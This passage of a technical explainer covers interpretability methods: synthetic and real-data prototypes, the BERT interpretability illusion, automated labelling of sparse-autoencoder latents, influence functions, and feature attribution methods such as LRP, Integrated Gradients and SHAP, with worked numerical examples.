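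For each layer, they ranked the activations that an image causes from lowest to highest and measured how well the rankings for two images agree (the Spearman rank correlation). They made three comparisons:

- photographs of the same class with each other, which gives s_same, the most similarity a good synthetic image could be expected to reach
- photographs of different classes, which gives s_diff, the similarity to expect from unrelated images
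- synthetic images of a class with photographs of that class, which gives s_syn

They then rescaled the third result so that 0 stands for unrelated photographs and 1 for photographs of the same class:

normalized similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

If the correlation in some layer were 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.12 between a synthetic cat and a cat photograph, the normalized similarity would be (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1.

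The researchers estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in all 138 of the network's layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years, so they used ten randomly chosen classes, ten synthetic images per class and a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

The normalized similarity stayed near zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane would. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

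Low similarity in the earliest layers would matter little, because those layers respond to edges and textures, but it continued into layers that earlier research had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Any unusual image might give low similarity, and synthetic images look unlike photographs. The researchers tested this possibility with two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO, which contains only things outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the kind of photograph was therefore not enough to produce the low similarity,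 although synthetic images may be much further from ImageNet than either collection is.

Photographs of a class can share features besides the class itself, which might lower the score of a good prototype somewhat but does not easily explain a score near zero over most of the network. For example, aeroplane photographs share blue skies, which raises s_same, and a good prototype could reasonably leave the sky out.

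The check covered only class units in one network and one method of making synthetic images, so the results could differ elsewhere. A prototype that passes the check could also still misrepresent what a unit responds to. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check because it activates the layers much as the photographs do, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

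### Why a peak does not determine the rest of a function

A deeper problem would remain even if the search always found the true maximum, and Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about it. They assume that the search returns the exact inputs at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, along with the exact activations at those inputs. Someone may then use any rule to predict the unit's activation for every other input from these results.

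One simple rule is to always guess the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, the guess is ½ and is never off by more than ½. According to the theorem, no rule guarantees a smaller error unless the person knows more about the unit, because for any rule and any unit, there is some unit with the same four results on which the rule is off by at least half the range for some input.

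Two functions of a single input x between 0 and 1, adapted from the proof, show why:

A(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

B(x) = min(1, 2x)

| x | A(x) | B(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. Someone who knows only these four facts must make the same prediction for both functions at x = 0.5, where A returns 0 and B returns 1, so the prediction will be wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The problem remains without the flat parts. If A rose to 0.05 at x = 0.5 and B to 0.95, each would have a single highest point and a single lowest point, and they would still differ by 0.9 there.

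Networks can easily compute both functions. A is a single unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and B is the two-switch unit from the first section with both switches set to x. With two separate switches, A becomes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which needs both switches on, and B becomes min(1, x1 + x2), which needs only one. Both functions give 0 when both switches are off and 1 when both are on, so (1, 1) can serve as the prototype of either. Similarly, a picture of a horse with a rider could be the prototype of a unit that requires both or of a unit that responds to either one.

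Geirhos and colleagues work out how much a person must already know about a function for its highest and lowest points to be informative. The table below lists the ten kinds of function they consider, from the least prior knowledge to the most. The middle column covers both exact predictions and predictions within a chosen margin of error, because the answer is the same for both.

| What the person knows about the function | Can they reliably predict its values? | Can they reliably tell whether a value is nearer the top or the bottom? |
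|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| Its steepness stays below a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs grow (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never bends downwards (convex) | No | No |
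| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions A and B account for most of the negative answers, because both are neural networks, consist of straight pieces and never decrease. They also show how a limit on slope can help. If a function must rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and its slope can never exceed 1, it must be the straight line between the two points. If the limit is 2, both A and B are possible. For convex functions, the proof allows some improvement on the halfway guess, but any rule can still be wrong by a quarter of the range.

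The method can fail even for a weighted sum of two inputs. The functions x1 and 1 − x2 both return 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first returns 1 and the second 0. The difficulty arises because each input must stay between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on large inputs could help with functions of this kind. By the formula for the penalized search in the previous section, the optimized input for a weighted sum is proportional to the weights, so it shows which inputs the function uses and in which direction. The penalty turns photographic prototypes grey, and although it makes the prototype informative for a simple enough function, deep networks are not that simple.

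The theorem's limitation applies to natural images as well as synthetic ones. Two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently close to those points, so a set of photographs that strongly activate a unit does not determine its behaviour. The photographs do pass the layer check, because the network processes them like other natural images.

The theorem is harder to assess in practice. It guarantees that a misleading partner exists for any unit, but not that training on real data often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open and point out that their examples are simple functions that training could easily produce. The proof also counts an error at any possible input, including images of pure noise, whereas people mostly care about photographs. Someone could reasonably hope that real units behave better than the worst case, but looking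 at the prototype can't show whether they do.

### How people still score above chance

People in the experiments predicted activations from synthetic images better than by guessing. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of success but not success in particular cases. A participant who sees yellow and black stripes and picks the photograph of a bee is applying their own rule, which may work for the unit in question. But for every unit the rule works for, it would fail for another unit with the same prototype, and Geirhos and colleagues know of no way for the participant to tell in advance which unit they are looking at.

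The task was also easier than the one in the theorem. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to choose between a photograph at the top of a unit's range and one at the bottom, instead of asking about a randomly chosen input. A photograph near the top probably shares visible features with the prototype, so participants could do well without knowing anything about the middle of the range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs in their 2023 experiment, most of the advantage from synthetic images disappeared, as one would expect if people had learned only about the top of the range.

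The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from a prototype. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using human scores from the 2023 experiment. For each unit, they started from photographs that activate it strongly, raised the activation further with gradient ascent, and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. In a linear unit, the direction would not change. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to have higher human scores (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to the scores. Geirhos and colleagues describe this evidence as very preliminary, and it supports the explanation only weakly.

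### Exploration alongside real examples

Supporters of synthetic prototypes rarely claim that they are enough on their own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and presented it as one tool among several. Researchers could then use it alongside photographs to form ideas about a unit, and test those ideas in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues partly agree. They recommend synthetic images for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always together with other methods, including real examples.

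Some evidence supports this use. Graham and colleagues used optimized prompts to correct some published descriptions of latents. The brain-model study reports that optimized images recovered preferences that neuroscientists already knew from real brains, so researchers could check the images against independent evidence.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues combined synthetic images with real ones to inspect concept directions, which are patterns of activation that researchers train a simple classifier to associate with a concept such as "horse". A classifier's accuracy cannot show whether it has learned the concept. The researchers trained classifiers without any examples of the target concept, using images that an earlier classifier had mistaken for it, and these still reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for normal classifiers. A classifier for "horse" may therefore have learned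 the surroundings of horses, and a researcher can notice this by looking at images. The researchers found their synthetic images hard to interpret but consistent with the real examples.

It is less clear whether synthetic images add much once real examples are available. In the occlusion experiment, participants did no better with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images than with either kind alone. This result counts against the assumption that the two kinds of image complement each other, but the experiment asked for only one type of prediction, so the mixture could still be useful for coming up with ideas. Some participants in the earlier experiments also said that synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of.

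Synthetic prototypes and the photographs that most activate a unit both come from the top of its activation range, so they can miss the same things. A researcher who sees the same theme in both may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Anyone able to modify a network can also change its synthetic prototypes almost at will with little effect on its accuracy, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work that manipulated the most activating photographs too. They therefore advise against relying on synthetic prototypes when auditing a network that someone else trained. A researcher with a trustworthy network can still use the pictures to form a hypothesis, but has to test it on inputs that were not used to form it, including photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range.

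## Choosing prototypes from real data

Researchers can choose prototypes from real data in two ways. They can run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs that activate a unit most strongly or get the highest scores for a class. The photographs that did better than synthetic images in the last section came from this kind of ranking. Researchers can also look for a small set of inputs that together resemble the whole class, whether or not any of them gets an extreme score.

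### A small set that represents a class

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, presented MMD-critic, an algorithm that picks a representative set. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that returns a number near 1 for two very similar inputs and near 0 for two very different ones. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For n data points x and m prototypes z, the quantity to minimize is

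MMD² = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ_i Σ_j k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j)

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains the three terms of MMD². The first is the average similarity of the prototypes to each other, so near-duplicates raise it. The second is twice the average similarity between prototypes and data points. The third is the average similarity of the data points to each other, which does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the data point that lowers MMD² the most.

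Suppose a class has ten horse photographs, five with a rider, three in a field and two in a stable. To keep the arithmetic simple, let k be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

| Prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| One rider | 0.38 |
| One field | 0.78 |
| One stable | 0.98 |
| Two riders | 0.38 |
| One rider, one stable | 0.18 |
| One rider, one field | 0.08 |

The algorithm picks a rider first and then a field, because a second rider would bring no improvement. A ranking by class score might have returned two riders.

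The set still leaves out the stable, so MMD-critic adds criticisms, which are data points that the prototypes represent poorly. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes the rule. For each data point, the algorithm computes the witness function

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_j k(x, x_j) − (1/m) Σ_i k(x, z_i)

and selects the points where it is largest, which are those with many neighbours in the data but few among the prototypes. In the example, f is 0 for a rider, −0.2 for a field and 0.2 for a stable, so a stable photograph becomes the criticism.

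In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, the chosen prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data. A classifier that gave each input the label of its nearest prototype also performed competitively. Both results concern the data, and a neural network trained on that data may use it differently. If the kernel compares pixels, MMD-critic selects the same horse images for a classifier that relies on the source tag as for one that recognizes the animal. If researchers apply the kernel to a layer's activations instead, the selection depends on which inputs the layer represents similarly, but it still does not show which features raise the class score.

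### What the top of a ranking leaves out

A ranking of images by activation depends on the network, but the highest-ranked images, like a synthetic prototype, come from the top of a unit's range. As a hypothetical example, suppose a unit responds to large yellow areas and a researcher runs 10,000 photographs through the network.

| Activation | Photographs | School buses among them |
|---|---|---|
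| Above 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 to 8 | 480 | 60 |
| 1 to 4 | 2,500 | 70 |
| Below 1 | 7,000 | 0 |

A researcher looks at the nine photographs that activate a unit most, or even the top 20, sees only school buses and labels the unit "school bus". But only 80 of the 500 photographs that activate it above 4 show a bus. The others might show lemons, taxis and sunflowers. Later layers receive the unit's output for those photographs too, so the label misdescribes most of what the unit contributes to the network.

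The ranking also depends on the dataset. If the researcher had searched a dataset of food photographs, the top nine might all have been lemons, and "lemon" would have seemed just as certain.

### One unit in BERT, three clear meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with a real network, the language model BERT, which Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at the marker that opens the sentence. They treated each number as a unit and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

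Among 164,246 questions from Quora, three of the top questions for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a 1940 air battle or plans for a football stadium. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each search alone would have given a clear answer, but the three answers have nothing obvious in common.

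To find out how common this was, the researchers added 203,736 sentences from a wider sample of Wikipedia and examined sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen units or one of 33 random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights. Another 29 sets were random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

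Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Units showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as units did, a clear theme in a unit's top ten is no evidence that the network uses that unit for anything in particular.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

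Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by treating each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Sentences from different datasets mostly lie in different regions, and a simple linear classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from. A search along the same direction therefore ends in a different region for each dataset. Neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the ten sentences farthest along the direction can share a theme unrelated to that direction.

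The researchers distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any point and moving along it, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics, for example.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

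To test for directions, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a unit's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In any one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of unit-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in four independent datasets, so BERT seems to have some global directions, which mostly involve pronouns and common verbs, but most of the regularities held only within some of the datasets.

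Even a global direction would be hard to recognize from its top sentences, because a sentence usually involves several concepts. The same unusual sentences also kept reappearing. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 units, and the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. Even removing the farthest 10% did not eliminate the illusion. The annotators also contributed to it, since one found 1.6 patterns per direction examined and another found only 0.56.

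Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study may avoid the illusion. They chose units whose outgoing weights promote one particular next word, such as "as" or "number". These units are more likely to have a consistent role whatever the text. They also searched The Pile, which combines many kinds of text, and each set of top prompts came from at least two of its parts. This guards well against dependence on one dataset, but it does not address the rest of the activation range. Neo and colleagues list their focus on the strongest activations as a limitation.

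### Labels written by language models

Large models have too many units for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read the texts that activate a unit and write a short description of what those texts have in common. Researchers now mostly apply this procedure to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which the second section introduced.

The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates a layer's activations, the list of numbers x, as

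x ≈ x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b

Here d_j is the direction of latent j, z_j is how active that latent is, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the z values from x by multiplying by a matrix of weights, adding a bias and applying a function that sets most results to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a typical autoencoder turns a layer's 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, of which perhaps 160 are active for a given token.

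Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical labelling procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 of the texts that activate a latent most.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a concise description of the concept they share.
3. Assemble 50 texts that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random texts that do not.
4. Give a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and ask it which of the 100 texts activate the latent.

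The score is the share of correct answers. Because the test includes weaker activations, it can show that a label like "school bus" is too narrow for a unit that also responds to lemons. However, the label is still based on the strongest activations.

Other scores test descriptions on individual tokens. In simulation, a model predicts each token's activation from the description, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. In fuzzing, a model receives texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting matches the description. Many researchers use fuzzing because simulation takes more computation.

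A plausible description can still score poorly. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when an attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens, helps to activate a next-word unit. The descriptions for GPT-2 Large scored about 0.58 on average, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4 identified shared meanings and phrases well but missed heads that responded to repetition, because the repeated phrase differed from one example to the next.

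### What a feature does to the output

All of these scores test whether a label predicts when a latent becomes active. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a latent also affects the text the model writes, and that its activating inputs may not reveal this effect. One latent in their examples activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. When the researchers amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. Together, these facts suggest a more accurate description, the idea of war in a business or social setting, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

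They compared labels based on top-activating texts with labels from two output-based methods. One multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The other amplifies the latent while the model processes random prompts and records which tokens' scores change the most. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the tokens.

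To test a label against inputs, the researchers had another model write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. To test it against outputs, they amplified the latent while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge model then had to pick the resulting set of texts from three. The other two came from amplifying random latents, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

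Across four language models and several kinds of feature, labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. Combining all the methods generally gave the best results on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, and it relies on a judge model, so small differences between methods on that test mean little.

The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, they described different aspects that made sense together, or the output description was a more general version of the input one.

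The choice of dataset also affects which latents appear "dead", meaning that no text in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma 2 2B and used the output descriptions to construct new prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token.

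Poor performance on outputs may be partly due to the autoencoders. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) built features from groups of a model's own units that are active together, and they too wrote labels from top-activating texts. On new texts, the features matched their labels about as well as autoencoder latents did. Amplifying the features pushed the model's writing towards the labelled concept more effectively than amplifying the latents did.

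### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

A label can predict a feature's activations well even if the feature does not reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on versions of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random weights. One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, another kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else, and a third used the weights from before training.

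For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model label them and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while in the smaller models the gap was wider. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, and those scores were close to chance. The procedure can therefore produce low scores, but it did not do so for networks that had learned nothing.

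The text itself may explain why latents from a random network can be easy to label. Most words are rare, and even a random network gives each token its own consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to single words and are therefore easy to label. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in deeper layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract ideas. In the random versions, it was usually lower and did not grow in this way. The autoencoders had found something different in the trained model, but the label scores did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features.

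Earlier evidence suggests that comparisons with random networks do not always come out this way. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as forks, are not necessarily rare, so the data provide less ready-made structure for a random network to pass on.

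The 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The labels for this version scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as changing which country Paris is in without changing its language, this version scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoder 0.72.

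But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so training could still adjust the latents considerably. When the researchers froze the directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The tests can therefore distinguish an ordinary autoencoder from one with frozen random directions, but not reliably from one whose random directions can turn by up to 37 degrees.

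Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data well without finding most of the true directions. The researchers present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

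*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis seemed to show activity related to human emotions. The paper recommends comparing any interpretability finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomized network, and calls this a low bar. Identifiability is a harder problem, because several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. In the invented example, "school bus" and "yellow" both fit the top 20 photographs, and a comparison with a random network would not show which is correct.

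### The training examples behind one decision

Real examples can also serve as decision explanations. An influence function estimates how one decision would change if a particular training example had been missing. Koh and Liang brought this technique from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. For a training set of n examples, the estimated change in the model's error on a test input after removing example z is

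change ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_test and g_z are the gradients, with respect to the model's weights, of the error on the test input and on the training example z. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. If the result is positive, removing z would increase the error, so z helped the model with this input. Ranking the training examples by this number shows which ones mattered most.

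The formula approximates the effect of retraining without an example. Suppose that a model has a single weight θ and always predicts θ, its error is ½(x − θ)², and its training values are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to their mean, 3. For the value 6, the gradient is −3 and H is 1, so the estimated change in θ after removing it is −1, which gives 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimated change has the right direction but is a third too small, because the removed example is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, it would be only 0.1% too small.

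Even an exact answer about the effect of removing one training example can miss a cause. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the other remains. The two copies act like the switches in the two-switch unit.

Deep networks pose a further difficulty because their training error can have many low points, and retraining may end at a different one. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2020 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also varied with the network's width, the penalty on large weights during training and the test input. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates often approximate a different quantity quite well, roughly the effect of adjusting the trained network to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions and its weights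 close to what they were. On this reading, influence scores can still help researchers find mislabelled training examples, but they do not reliably show what a network would have decided if it had been trained without a given example.

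## Scoring the parts of an input behind one decision

Feature attribution methods score the parts of an input, whereas influence functions trace a decision back to training examples. The common attribution methods define a part's contribution to the output differently, so they can give different scores for the same decision.

### What would change the score

The simplest method is sensitivity analysis. Montavon and colleagues define its score for feature i as the square of the gradient:

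R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

Here f is the class score, and the gradient is taken at the input being explained. A single backward pass gives the scores for all features. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not the class score, so their sum measures how steeply the class score changes around this input.

Suppose a car detector computes f = x1 + 3x2, where x1 measures how much wheel is visible and x2 how much headlight. In a photograph with x1 = 5 and x2 = 0, the whole score of 5 comes from the wheels. Sensitivity analysis, which squares the partial derivatives, gives the wheels 1 and the headlights 9. These values correctly indicate that adding a headlight would raise the score fastest, but they don't explain the photograph's current score, because it shows no headlight.

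When both switches are on, the output of the two-switch unit is flat at 1, so the gradient is 0 for both. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records how much the output falls, also gives both switches 0, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. It takes more computation than the gradient, since it needs an extra run of the network for every feature.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score closer to the second question:

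R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In the car detector, wheels now score 5 and headlights score 0. A feature gets a nonzero score only if it is present and the network reacts to it. In a network whose units compute max(0, z) and have no biases, the feature scores add up exactly to the class score.

Biases break this rule. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 its output is 0.01, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01 and leaves −10 for the bias. At x = 9.99 the score is 0, so raising x by only 0.02 raises its score by 10.01. The method also implicitly compares the input with one made of zeros. For the two-switch unit, it multiplies 1 by a gradient of 0, so both switches get 0 although the output is 1.

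### Passing the score back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score at the top of the network and divide it among the units of the layer below, then repeat this down to the pixels. A unit j with relevance R_j distributes it in proportion to what each unit i contributed to it:

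R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) · R_j

If a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, it passes down 4 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixel scores, which take only one backward pass to compute, add up to the class score.

Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by this conservation requirement, which several formulas satisfy. One popular family of formulas treats positive and negative contributions separately and has two adjustable constants. Montavon and colleagues report that one setting of these constants worked well on a smaller image network, while another was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Readers therefore need to know which rule produced an LRP heatmap to interpret it.

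LRP scores can change more smoothly than those from the gradient methods. For max(x1, x2), gradient times input assigns the whole score to the larger input, so the score jumps from one input to the other when their values cross. Montavon and colleagues show that a version of LRP shifts the score gradually.

Its weakness is that the scores can depend on how a network is wired, even when the output is the same. The network in the first section computes the two-switch unit as 1 − h, with h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). Another network computes the same function as u − v, with u = max(0, x1 + x2) and v = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). With both switches on, h is 0, so the formula above divides zero by zero. In the other network, u is 2 and v is 1, so u gets a relevance of 2 and v gets −1. Each switch receives half of each, for a total of ½. If the biases also count as contributors, both networks give 0 to each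 switch and 1 to the biases. This version of LRP amounts to gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this equivalence for networks built from piecewise linear units.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider it a defect if a method scores inputs differently for two networks that compute the same function, because training could end at either network for reasons unrelated to the task. Their argument is convincing if the question is which inputs matter to the output. But someone who wants to know how a particular network combines its inputs may reasonably want the scores to depend on its internal structure.

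### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues represent the absence of a cause with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients on the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This method, Integrated Gradients, counts the part of the line where the output was still rising, even if the output is flat at the input. The scores from the exact integral always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually suffice, with one gradient computation per point, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

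The points on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (α, α), and the output at each point is min(1, 2α). The gradient with respect to each switch is 1 until α reaches ½, and 0 after that. Its average is ½, so each switch gets a score of ½.

From the baseline (1, 0), the points are (1, α), and the output is 1 at every point. Both switches get a score of 0, because the first never changes and the second has no effect. The output is the same at the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to divide between them.

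The scores depend on the route from (0, 0). If the route turns on the first switch completely and then the second, the first gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends that the baseline for integrated gradients contain no signal and get a score near zero from the network. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and the attributions could then reflect features of that photograph. A black image meets both conditions for object recognition. But the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the input and baseline values of pixel i, so every black pixel gets an attribution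 of 0, even if the network recognizes a panther by its black fur.

Integrated Gradients has helped people find faults in models. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they require, it scored the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which they could confirm by inspecting the design.

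### Averaging over combinations of features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes its scores from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the n features in a set N, and the earnings are the model's output:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N without i} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

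The value v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the features in the set S. The formula gives the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

For the two-switch unit with (0, 0) as the baseline, whichever switch comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each switch comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the output is 1 throughout, so both get 0.

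These numbers match those from Integrated Gradients, but the methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the input that limits the output. The Shapley calculation gives ½ to each because neither input can raise the output alone. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

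Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This proof is a large part of the method's appeal, but it doesn't cover how to compute v(S), and most models can't run with some of their inputs missing.

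Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several answers and conclude that the differences between them leave the uniqueness result "meaningless". The missing features can take their values from

- one chosen baseline
- rows drawn at random from the data, with the outputs averaged
- only those rows that match the known features (the conditional version)

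*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that drawing rows at random gives the same scores as using each row as the baseline in turn and averaging the results. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional Shapley values standard, but notes that the distribution they require is usually unknown, so people have to estimate it.

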